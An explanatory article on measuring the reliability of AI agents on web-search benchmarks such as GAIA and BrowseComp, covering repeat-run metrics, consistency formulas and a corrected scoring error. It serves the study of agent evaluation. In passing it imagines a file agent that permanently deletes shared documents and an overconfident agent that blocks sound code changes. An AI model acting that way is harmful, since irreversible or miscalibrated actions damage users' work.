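# Measuring the reliability of AI agents on web search and general reasoning tasks

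## Agents, web search tasks and what an accuracy score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web, opening a page or running code, sees the result, and chooses again until it gives an answer. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and usually publish accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. Reliability is broader and covers whether the agent would get the same task right again, whether it copes with a reworded request or a tool that times out, how well its stated confidence predicts whether it is right, and how much damage its mistakes do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured these properties separately from accuracy for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic,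 released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

### One question from start to finish

One question in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, is how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients between January and May 2018, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. In *GAIA* (2023), Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues list the steps that the question's writer took to answer it. The writer searched Google for "nih", opened nih.gov, typed "h pylori acne" into the site's search box, narrowed the results to clinical trials, opened the right one, checked its dates, switched to a tabular view and scrolled down to the enrolment figure, which was 90. These eight steps took eight minutes and used only a browser.

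An agent takes similar steps, but the language model inside it can only produce text. Ordinary software called the scaffold gives the model its tools, carries out the actions it requests, returns the results and controls when it stops. On the acne question, the scaffold first sends the model the question, a list of tools and an instruction about the answer's format (GAIA's standard instruction specifies a number or as few words as possible). The model requests a search, and the scaffold runs it and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model picks a result, and the scaffold fetches the page and adds the trial's record to the text too. The model can search again if the dates are wrong, but if they match, it writes 90 as its final answer and the scaffold ends the run. A run is one complete attempt at one task, and its sequence of actions is called the trajectory.

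Two runs on the same question can differ in many ways. The model may word its query differently, open a news item instead of the official record, or choose another trial of the same bacterium. The search engine's results can also vary. In *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) noticed that the same query returned a different ranking of pages each time, so they had their agent submit every query several times and keep the pages that came up most often.

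The scaffold's settings also matter. Rabanser and colleagues gave each GAIA task ten minutes and allowed up to three retries when a call to a model provider failed. Changing those limits or the search tool creates a different agent, even if the model stays the same.

### The tasks

GAIA has 466 questions, which are meant to be simple for people in concept, though often tedious, and to have one short answer each. Its designers withheld the answers to 300 for a public leaderboard. Most independent tests therefore use the open validation set, which has 165 questions in the version that the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) uses. This leaderboard, known as HAL, is a Princeton project that runs many agents on the same software. Rabanser and colleagues ran their experiments on it.

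The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and no more than about five steps, Level 2 questions need a combination of tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps. Mialon and colleagues apply these limits loosely, counting the acne question as Level 1 although it takes eight steps. Two more people answered every question independently, and the team fixed or dropped any on which the answers differed. These checkers scored 92% on the valid questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins in 2023. By 2025, HAL had recorded a score of 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the validation set.

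A short program grades the agent's answer by standardizing its format and checking for a near-exact match with the reference. This takes little computation and no subjective judgment, but it ignores the trajectory. An agent that guessed 90 would get the same mark as one that found the trial and read the table. Mialon and colleagues list this among GAIA's limitations, since several routes can lead to a right answer and they saw no simple way to grade them.

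BrowseComp, which researchers at OpenAI published in 2025, is a purer test of search. According to Allabadi and colleagues, the writer of each of its 1,266 questions first picked a person, place or thing, then chose a set of properties that together fit nothing else, and asked for the answer that has them all. One question asks for a short-lived television series of the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and the child of someone who had spent over thirty years in law enforcement. The title is hard to find because no single clue makes a good search query, but anyone who has it can check it fairly quickly. The writers made sure that another person could not answer within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's own research agent also failed.

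More time helps people only somewhat. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later benchmark of the same type, human searchers had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and they solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. In October 2026, the top agent on Steel.dev, a website that tracks published scores, scored 92.2% on BrowseComp.

BrowseComp's answers are short, like GAIA's, but the grader is usually an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the agent's answer with the reference. Both benchmarks send agents to the live web. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) lists this as a limitation of BrowseComp because an outside company controls which pages a search can reach and how they are ranked, and both change over time.

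*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a closed environment instead. A language model plays a customer of an airline or online shop, and the agent must handle the customer's request with database tools while following a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed.

### What one figure hides

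Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. Its success rate on that task is *c*/*n*, and its accuracy is the average of those rates across all tasks. Researchers also write this as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Published figures commonly come from one run per task, so each task contributes either a 0 or a 1, and the figures don't show how much results vary from run to run.

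That variation is hard to avoid on web tasks. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats correctness on even a single GAIA question as random, because agents retrieve live results and then reason over them in several steps. Mialon and colleagues call GAIA robust to the randomness of text generation because only the final answer counts. This is true of the grading, since two differently worded runs that both end in 90 get the same mark, but the final answer can still change from one run to the next.

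Two agents can both score 60% on GAIA's 165 tasks, which is 99 correct answers, but differ in how consistent they are. Suppose the first solves the same 99 tasks every time and fails the other 66, while the second has a 60% chance of solving each task. A single run cannot distinguish them. Over five runs, the first agent solves 99 tasks every time, and the second solves about 13 every time, on average. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the first is far easier to manage. Its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

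Readers also can't tell from an accuracy score how much of it is due to the model, the search tool, the agent's set-up or chance. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used 830 of BrowseComp's questions and replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so that the search tool could be changed while everything else stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer one that matches by meaning. The agent's set-up also matters, though less. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* page lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% when it works alone and 88.5% in a set-up with several agents. Scores also vary by chance. When OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, compared search providers in August 2026, its best result was 89.0% for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% confidence range from 86.2% to 91.3%. That range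 includes the 90.8% and 90.4% that Steel.dev gives for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

A high score on a search benchmark may not reflect much searching. *LiveBrowseComp* took the tools away and let models answer BrowseComp's questions from memory, with four attempts at each. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% right at least once, and tools added another 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20.4% from memory and gained 49.4 points from tools. Their totals are close, at 73.0% and 69.8%, but the two agents are very different for someone asking about last week's events, because only the part of the score that comes from searching will carry over to those questions.

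### Four properties from safety engineering

Running the agent more times and fully describing its scaffold would fix some of this, but wouldn't show what happens when conditions change or how much harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues sort the missing information into four properties, with twelve measures in total, and illustrate each property with an imagined case.

Consistency is repeatable behaviour under identical conditions. If an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, and approves it three times and denies it twice, it is inconsistent, whichever answer is correct. Robustness is how much of its performance an agent keeps when the conditions change but the task stays the same. A booking agent is not robust to changes in wording if it finds the right flight for a customer who wants to leave on "Friday morning" but the wrong one for a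 colleague who writes "Friday AM".

Predictability concerns whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. For example, a software team might let an agent block code changes whenever it reports more than 85% confidence, then find out a month later that the verdicts it gave with 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time. By then, the agent would have held up dozens of sound changes. Safety, the fourth property, concerns how severe the consequences of failure are. Two file-management agents might both complete 80% of their tasks, but one sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Their accuracy is identical, but the second agent's failures do more harm.

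Engineers in other industries have worked with all four for decades. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically and equipment to be tested under extremes of temperature, vibration and lightning. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate how likely each one is. The car industry standard ISO/PAS 21448 covers a kind of failure that agents share, in which every component works as designed but the system still fails because a sensor has met a situation beyond its limits. Aircraft certification sets its targets according to the severity of a failure, aiming for a probability below one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic ones.

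AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a plain-language post by the same team, stresses that these fields arrived at the four properties independently. That is a decent reason to take the list seriously, but a weaker one than it seems, because the Princeton team decided which practice belongs under which heading and concedes that reliability could be divided differently. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores for each property on GAIA and τ-bench.

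In this scheme, "safety" covers only the harm an agent does while carrying out legitimate tasks, not whether a model would help with a harmful one. Attacks, such as hiding instructions in a web page to hijack an agent, are also out of scope. Defending against an adversary who looks for the worst case is a separate field. The subject here is ordinary variation and accidental faults, such as a careless phrase, a date in an unfamiliar format, or a search tool that times out.

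Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy is not enough to track, because an agent can score highly on a benchmark's own wording and degrade sharply under minor changes to it. They grant that an agent that is always right is also consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. BrowseComp scores above 90% somewhat weaken this second argument, but the first does not depend on it.

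### Why the textbook definition does not fit yet

Reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. An engineer can specify every part of this definition for a water pump. Failure means the flow drops below some rate, the period might be ten thousand hours, and the conditions are a range of temperatures and pressures.

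Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can yet do the same for an agent. First, failure is ambiguous, since an agent may reach a correct result by an unsafe route or break a rule that no one wrote down. An agent that answers 90 to the acne question by a lucky guess has succeeded by GAIA's standard, but many users would disagree. Second, the demands on an agent are open-ended. Engineers normally work from an operational profile, a description of which requests a system will meet and how often, but none exists for a tool that accepts any instruction and can open any page. Third, the operating conditions are unstable, because agents behave partly at random and the software, data and users around them keep changing.

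These reasons matter less inside a benchmark than outside it. τ-bench has a fixed list of tasks and a strict test of success, so one can estimate the chance of a failure-free run there. Extrapolating from that estimate to an airline's real customers is difficult, and such extrapolation is harder still on the open web.

The Princeton team therefore offers its measures as a working approximation and keeps the formal definition as a goal. Its scheme overlaps with dependability, a broader engineering concept that also includes uptime and ease of repair. The team leaves those two out because they depend more on the servers behind an agent than on the agent's behaviour. It points out that software reliability engineering began in much the same way, with practitioners counting defects and estimating failure rates before formal models appeared.

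## Repeated runs: does the agent succeed every time on the same task?

The most direct way to test an agent's reliability is to give it the same task more than once. Rabanser and colleagues had each model attempt every GAIA and τ-bench task five times, with the same wording and tools, and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. There are several ways to combine these results into a score, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two agents.

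Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. Both equal accuracy when *k* is 1, but as *k* grows, pass@*k* rises and pass^*k* falls. An agent that solves a question 60% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in five runs, but only an 8% chance of five successes.

Pass@*k* suits work in which someone can easily check answers and discard the bad ones, as a programmer can by running tests. It also suits testing whether a model can produce an answer at all, which is why *LiveBrowseComp* reports its from-memory scores as pass@4. Pass^*k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, fits customer service better because each customer gets one run and nobody checks the result first.

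The Princeton scheme uses outcome consistency, which measures how much the runs on a task agree, regardless of whether they succeed. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. With five runs, a task can only score 1 (all five agree), 0.36 (one run differs) or 0.04 (a three–two split).

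### Working out the scores from a few runs

Nobody knows an agent's true chance of success on a task, so researchers estimate pass@*k* and pass^*k* from a limited number of runs. For a task with *n* runs and *c* successes, the standard estimators are:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The first formula gives the share of those choices in which at least one run succeeded, and the second gives the share in which every run did. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, then of the ten possible pairs of runs, three contain two successes and nine contain at least one, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

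Squaring the observed success rate gives an estimate of pass^2 that is too high on average. For an observed rate of 0.6, that estimate is 0.36. The observed rate lands above the true one about as often as below it, but after squaring, the overestimates miss by more than the underestimates. The formulas above avoid this bias as long as the runs are independent. They need at least *k* runs, so five runs are too few to estimate pass^8.

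The scores can differ widely between two agents with equal accuracy, as a smaller version of the earlier example shows. Each agent attempts ten questions five times. Agent A solves the same six questions every time and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each question in three of its five runs. Both have an accuracy of 60%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
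| pass@2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| pass^2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| pass@5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| pass^5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Agent B is the better choice for someone who can recognise a right answer, because one of its five attempts will be correct. Someone who has to act on a single answer is better off with Agent A, but only if they know which six questions it answers correctly.

Agent A's perfect consistency score includes the four questions it always fails. An agent that failed all ten questions in every run would also score 1, so consistency means little without accuracy. Pass^*k* doesn't have this problem because it counts only successes.

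Outcome consistency also does not distinguish between different wrong answers. An agent that gave five different wrong figures for the enrolment in GAIA's acne trial would count as perfectly consistent on that question. Rabanser and colleagues motivate their measures partly with the case of a New York City chatbot that gave different, incorrect answers to ten journalists who had asked it the same question. Their formula would have given the chatbot a consistency score of 1 on that question, because all ten answers were wrong, although they argue that low outcome consistency would have exposed the fault. A measure that compared the text of the answers would have detected the differences.

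### The error in the first formula

The February 2026 version of the paper calculated outcome consistency differently, as 1 minus the ratio of the sample variance of a task's results to *p*(1 − *p*). Princeton University's *Methodology* describes the same calculation and adds that the software clipped the result to between 0 and 1.

The problem comes from using sample variance, which divides by *K* − 1, where *K* is the number of runs. For results that are all 0 or 1, sample variance equals *p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by *K*/(*K* − 1). With five runs, the ratio of sample variance to *p*(1 − *p*) was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so the formula gave −0.25, which clipping raised to 0. An agent that failed once in five attempts got the same score on that task as one that failed about half the time. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and the June version uses (2*p*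 − 1)² instead.

Princeton University attributes the error to the *K*/(*K* − 1) factor and says that the fix was to use the population variance, which divides by *K*. That change alone can't fix the score, because the population variance of pass/fail results is exactly *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing it by *p*(1 − *p*) still gives a ratio of 1, and a score of 0, for every task with both passes and failures. The smooth scale appears only when the divisor also changes, to 1/4, the largest variance a pass/fail task can have. The score is then 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

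The old scores are still useful if read as the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, a table of 12 agents that appears to predate the correction, has scores from 0.52 to 0.72. If so, between 28% and 48% of GAIA questions produced both a success and a failure in five attempts, depending on the agent. AI as Normal Technology's post about the preprint gives a range of 30% to 75%, and readers should interpret it the same way. Neither range is comparable with the current scores, which use the new formula and come from a repaired scaffold.

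### Five runs make agents look steadier than they are

The corrected formula is also biased. Agent B's results were more uniform than chance would usually produce. An agent with a true 60% chance of success on each question would succeed three times on some questions and two, four or five times on others, and the formula would count the questions with five successes as perfectly consistent.

The size of the effect follows from a standard result. If the true chance of success is *p*, the observed share varies around it with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. Putting this into the formula gives an expected score of:

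(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*

The first term is the true consistency, and the second is the bias. For a task that is a pure coin flip, the true consistency is 0, but the expected score with five runs is 0.2. Five coin flips have 32 equally likely outcomes. Two are unanimous and score 1, ten have one odd result and score 0.36, and twenty are three-two splits and score 0.04, so the average score is 0.2. With ten runs the expected score would fall to 0.1, and with twenty to 0.05.

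The bias is largest for erratic agents and disappears for perfectly steady ones, so it makes agents look more alike. An agent like B, with a true 60% chance of success on every task, would score 0.23 on average rather than 0.04, while Agent A would still score 1.

A reader who knows the number of runs, *K*, can remove the bias from a published average by multiplying its distance from 1 by *K*/(*K* − 1). With five runs, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.50, and 0.84 becomes 0.80. The same factor caused the problem in February. If the team had kept its sample variance and divided it by 1/4, the average would have been unbiased, but a single task whose runs split three to two would have scored −0.2.

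Princeton University justifies using the population variance by saying that the score should describe the runs that took place, not estimate a hypothetical population. That is reasonable for comparing 15 agents that all had five runs. But if another laboratory ran the same agent twenty times and found it less consistent, some of the difference would come from the formula. Users also want to know how the agent will behave on the next run, and a score that describes only past runs doesn't quite measure that.

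### Why identical runs come out differently

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable option, so the same input should give the same output.

Agents often don't succeed every time on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove random sampling as a source of variation, and name three remaining causes in the computing itself. The first is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A model's output depends on an enormous number of such sums. The second cause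 is batching. A provider's server processes requests from many customers together, in batches that vary in size with how busy the server is, and the batch size can change how the server splits up the sums. The third is scheduling, since the chip may finish parallel parts of a calculation in a different order each time.

These differences are tiny and matter only when two options are almost equally probable. But an agent makes thousands of such choices over a long run. If one of them changes a word in a search query, the search engine may return different pages, and the model then reads different text for the rest of the run. Changes in the search engine's rankings also add variation. Timing may matter too, because a slow server or web page can push a run past its time limit.

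The Princeton team couldn't set the temperature to zero for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, because the providers of these models don't let users choose the temperature. The team left them on their default settings, so their runs include deliberate randomness that the other models' runs lack, and the two groups' results are not fully comparable.

However, Rabanser and colleagues caution that some agents are most accurate at a temperature above zero, and someone who chose that setting for accuracy might get less consistent results than the published ones.

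### What five runs on GAIA found

On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, outcome consistency ranges from 0.58 to 0.84 across the 15 agents. The scores for Google's models are on the university's *Provider* page. The other three rows below match the accuracy and consistency figures that the project gives elsewhere for each model.

| Model | Accuracy on GAIA | Outcome consistency | Pairs of runs that disagree |
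|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 26% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 10% |

The last column gives the chance that two of the five runs on the same question, picked at random, had different outcomes. This equals 5/8 of the difference between 1 and the consistency score. For GPT-5.5, a quarter of all pairs disagreed, so a user who asked it a GAIA question twice would often get one right answer and one wrong answer.

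Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) ties with Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) on consistency, although Gemini is six times as accurate. Haiku is consistent mainly because it nearly always fails. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Haiku's result shows that consistent failure can produce the same pattern, and the score cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

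Pass^5, the share of questions an agent solves in all five runs, does distinguish these agents. The GAIA table omits it, but the accuracy and consistency columns limit its possible values if both come from the same five runs. In that case, GPT-5.5's pass^5 is between about 13% and 48%, although its accuracy is nearly 63%. Gemini 3.5 Flash's is between about 59% and 74%, and Claude 3 Haiku's cannot exceed its accuracy of 12.9%.

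Random sampling doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 do so badly here. The team did not class either as a reasoning model, so both should have run at temperature zero, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 with its default randomness. The web search and the length of the task may contribute to their low scores. On τ-bench, which has no web search, GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.80 in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

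But this difference between open and closed environments doesn't hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent on τ-bench than on GAIA (0.66 against 0.73), and so was Claude 3 Haiku (0.76 against 0.84), according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The τ-bench scores are also less precise because the team used only 26 of its tasks. If one task's results change from unanimous to a three–two split, the τ-bench average moves by almost 0.04, compared with 0.006 on GAIA.

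The set-up could be another reason. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark, and they called OpenAI's models through the older Chat Completions interface instead of the newer Responses interface. A different scaffold might change these models' consistency scores, and the team acknowledges that its results could depend on the scaffold.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared consistency across GAIA's three difficulty levels. It tended to rise steadily with difficulty for some models and fall steadily for others. They attribute the rises to low accuracy, since a model that can hardly solve any Level 3 questions fails them every time. They mostly did not find the dip at Level 2 that one might expect if agents always solved easy questions, always failed hard ones, and varied on those in between.

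Pass^5 figures are available for a different kind of work, routine office tasks. Toloka, which sells AI training data and evaluations, tested 18 models on such tasks in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 52% of the tasks in all five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 36%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open-weight model, solved 33%. Three models scored close to zero.

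GPT-5.5, the best agent, is closer to Agent A than to Agent B, at least on these tasks. Its score rises only to about 60% under Toloka's most generous scoring, so most of its successes must have come on tasks that it solved every time. Toloka's description of it as "roughly a coin flip" on such work is therefore wrong, since an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would solve only about 3% of them in all five runs.

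### Separating hard questions from unsteady agents

An agent's results on a benchmark vary because some questions are harder than others and because the agent may do better or worse on the same question from one run to the next. The intraclass correlation coefficient is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between questions. It is 1 if each question has the same outcome on every run and 0 if all questions have the same chance of success.

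For pass/fail results, the total variance is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the agent's accuracy. The part that comes from repeated runs is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the questions. The coefficient is therefore:

1 − average of *p*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *a*)]

Agent A has a coefficient of 1. Agent B resembles an agent with a true 60% chance of success on every question, whose coefficient would be 0. The coefficient uses the same information as outcome consistency but compares it with the most variation an agent of that accuracy could show, so it compares strong and weak agents more fairly. After a correction for the small number of runs, the GAIA scores imply a coefficient of about 0.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3 Haiku, even though their consistency scores are identical. The coefficient is about 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 0.41 for GPT-5.2.

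Tests from late 2025, with up to 64 runs per question, found a similar spread. GPT-4o's coefficient was as low as 0.30 on GAIA's Level 3 questions, so 70% of the variation in its results came from differences between runs of the same question. On FRAMES, a benchmark of information-retrieval questions, coefficients reached 0.71. GPT-5 had higher accuracy and a higher coefficient than older models.

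A reliable agent can still have a low coefficient. If an agent has a 95% chance of solving every question on a benchmark, its coefficient is 0, because no question is harder for it than any other. But its outcome consistency is 0.81, and most users would be happy with it. The coefficient depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty as well as on the agent, so it is best for comparing agents on the same benchmark. A difference between coefficients on GAIA and FRAMES may come partly from the questions.

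### How many runs are enough

A few runs give a fairly precise estimate of an agent's accuracy on a whole benchmark, because chance variation partly cancels out across questions. GPT-5.5's results on GAIA's 165 questions imply that accuracy from a single run has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points from run-to-run variation alone. Two runs by the same agent would differ by more than 5 points about one time in five. Averaging five runs cuts the standard error to about 1.2 points. When a leaderboard ranks agents on one run each and their scores are two or three points apart, their order is partly due to chance.

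Estimating average consistency doesn't take many runs either. Two per question are enough for an unbiased estimate, because the corrected formula needs only the share of questions on which the two runs disagree. More runs make the estimate more precise. In the tests with up to 64 runs, the intraclass correlation stabilized after 8 to 16 runs for easier questions but took up to 32 for the hardest.

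Measuring reliability on a single task takes many more runs. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding in five runs out of five. A perfect record over five runs therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below about 55%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers could count a test as passed if the agent succeeds in, for example, at least 95% of runs. Showing this for one task with 95% confidence would take 59 successes in a row, and showing a success rate of at least 99% would take 299.

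Few research teams could afford to run every question in a benchmark 59 times. Testing 15 models on 165 questions takes 12,375 attempts at five runs per question and about 146,000 at 59, not counting tests with reworded questions or broken tools. A company that wants an agent for a dozen recurring jobs could do this more easily, because it can limit its runs to those jobs.

Spreading the runs over time also helps. These calculations treat the runs as independent, but runs on the same afternoon use the same search index and mostly the same web pages. If the search engine ranks a misleading page first that day, an agent may fail every time and look consistent. Fifty-nine successes in one afternoon are weaker evidence of how the agent will perform next month, when some of the pages may have changed.

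## Variation in the path taken and in the cost

Two runs that both answer 90 to GAIA's acne question count as identical under outcome consistency, even if one read a dozen extra pages, cost more and left a reviewer more to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure how much an agent's actions, and its use of time, money and computing, vary between runs of the same task.

### Comparing two paths

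Suppose an agent answers a question twice, taking five actions each time:

- Run 1: search, search, open page, open page, run code
- Run 2: search, open page, search, open page, run code

Distributional consistency looks only at how often each type of action occurs. In both runs, 40% of the actions are searches, 40% open a page and 20% run code. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such sets of shares are. If *P* and *Q* are the shares in the two runs and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, the divergence is:

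½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

Each sum runs over the types of action. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no type of action in common. The score is 1 minus the divergence. Here the divergence is 0, so the score is 1.

Sequential consistency takes order into account. It uses the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Turning run 1 into run 2 takes two substitutions, at the second and third actions. Dividing the two edits by the length of the longer run gives 2/5, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.6. Five runs of a task make ten pairs, and the agent's score is the average over all pairs and tasks.

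Princeton University's description of its software differs from the paper in two ways. The software takes the square root of the divergence before subtracting it from 1, so small divergences lower the score more. A divergence of 0.04 gives a score of 0.96 without the square root and 0.80 with it. The software also compares only successful runs, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons. This leaves little data on weak agents such as Claude 3 Haiku, which, given its low accuracy on GAIA, can have succeeded more than once on at most 53 of the 165 questions.

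Neither measure accounts for what an action contains. Two runs that each search, open a page and answer get perfect scores even if they use different queries and read different pages. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) applied similar measures to coding and data agents in *Consistency as a Testable Property* and concluded that action labels are too coarse, since two runs can call the same tool with different settings. Leaving out these details is more serious for web search, where the query largely determines what the agent reads.

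### Comparing two bills

Resource consistency is based on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The formula averages this coefficient over several types of resource and converts it into a score:

exp(−average coefficient of variation)

An agent that uses the same resources on every run of a task scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. The mean for tokens is 25,500 and the standard deviation is 24,500, so the coefficient of variation is 0.96. For tool calls it is 22/25, or 0.88. The two coefficients average 0.92, so the score is exp(−0.92), or 0.40.

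An occasional run that uses far more resources than usual lowers the score more than one that uses far less. Over five runs, an agent that uses 1,000 tokens four times and 50,000 once scores 0.16 on tokens, while one that uses 50,000 four times and 1,000 once scores 0.61. This suits budgeting, since an occasional large bill is harder to plan for than an occasional saving.

Princeton University's list of resources includes the delay on each call to the model, so a busy server can lower the score of an agent that does the same thing every time. The university's page also includes failed runs, while the paper's appendix restricts the measure to successful ones. This difference could change the score considerably on hard questions, because a failing agent may keep searching until it runs out of time.

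### Similar actions in a different order

Princeton University's GAIA results include these scores for the seven models whose outcome consistency appears above:

| Model | Mix of actions | Order of actions | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
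| GPT-5.2 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

All 15 agents score higher for consistency in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions, by 0.16 on average. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a sign of weak planning.

A lower score for order than for mix is weak evidence for that, because under the paper's formula, which has no square root, the order score can never be higher. Any change in the mix of actions also requires edits to the sequence, while reordering the actions leaves the mix unchanged. The size of the gap is more informative, but even a large gap can be harmless. For example, an agent can look up two unrelated facts in either order, yet swapping them counts as two edits.

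Resource scores on GAIA range across the 15 agents from 0.54, an average coefficient of variation of about 62%, to 0.77, an average of about 26%. Resource use varies clearly less in τ-bench's closed environment. For most models, it is less predictable on GAIA's harder questions. Gemini models and many Claude models take far more actions on those questions, which the team calls a "try harder" strategy. Hard questions therefore cost more to run on these agents, and the cost is harder to predict.

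Studies of coding agents have found similar variation. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive run on a problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest, and the expensive runs tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, and that changing the task description had no measurable effect on the spread. Token use also varies outside coding. *TokenCast* (2026) reports a wide spread when GPT-5.4 repeated 48 tasks from four benchmarks, including one for search.

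### Changing paths as a warning of failure

An agent that takes different paths on repeated runs of the same question may be more likely to get it wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require the agent to combine facts from several passages. The agents could only search, retrieve a text or answer, yet they averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per question. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where it used at most two sequences and 41% to 65% where it used four or more.

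Much of this gap comes from difficulty, since hard questions can cause both varied paths and errors. Among questions that the models generally found easy, the gap fell from 45 points to 17 for Gemini 3 Pro and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, a link between varied paths and errors remained for three of the four models, though it was weak for two of them.

Agents' paths vary less in a closed environment. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 short tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The order of tool calls scored 0.87 on average on the Princeton team's edit-distance formula, compared with 0.53 to 0.79 on GAIA. The details the agents passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent,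 at 0.69.

Runs were correct 90% of the time where the sequence of tools was stable and 61% where it was not, while variation in the details had no significant link to success. But the grading marked a run wrong if it left out a required tool, which also changes the sequence, so the grading itself creates part of the link between sequence and success. The result for details may not hold on the open web, where the wording of a query matters more.

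### Findings and sources in research reports

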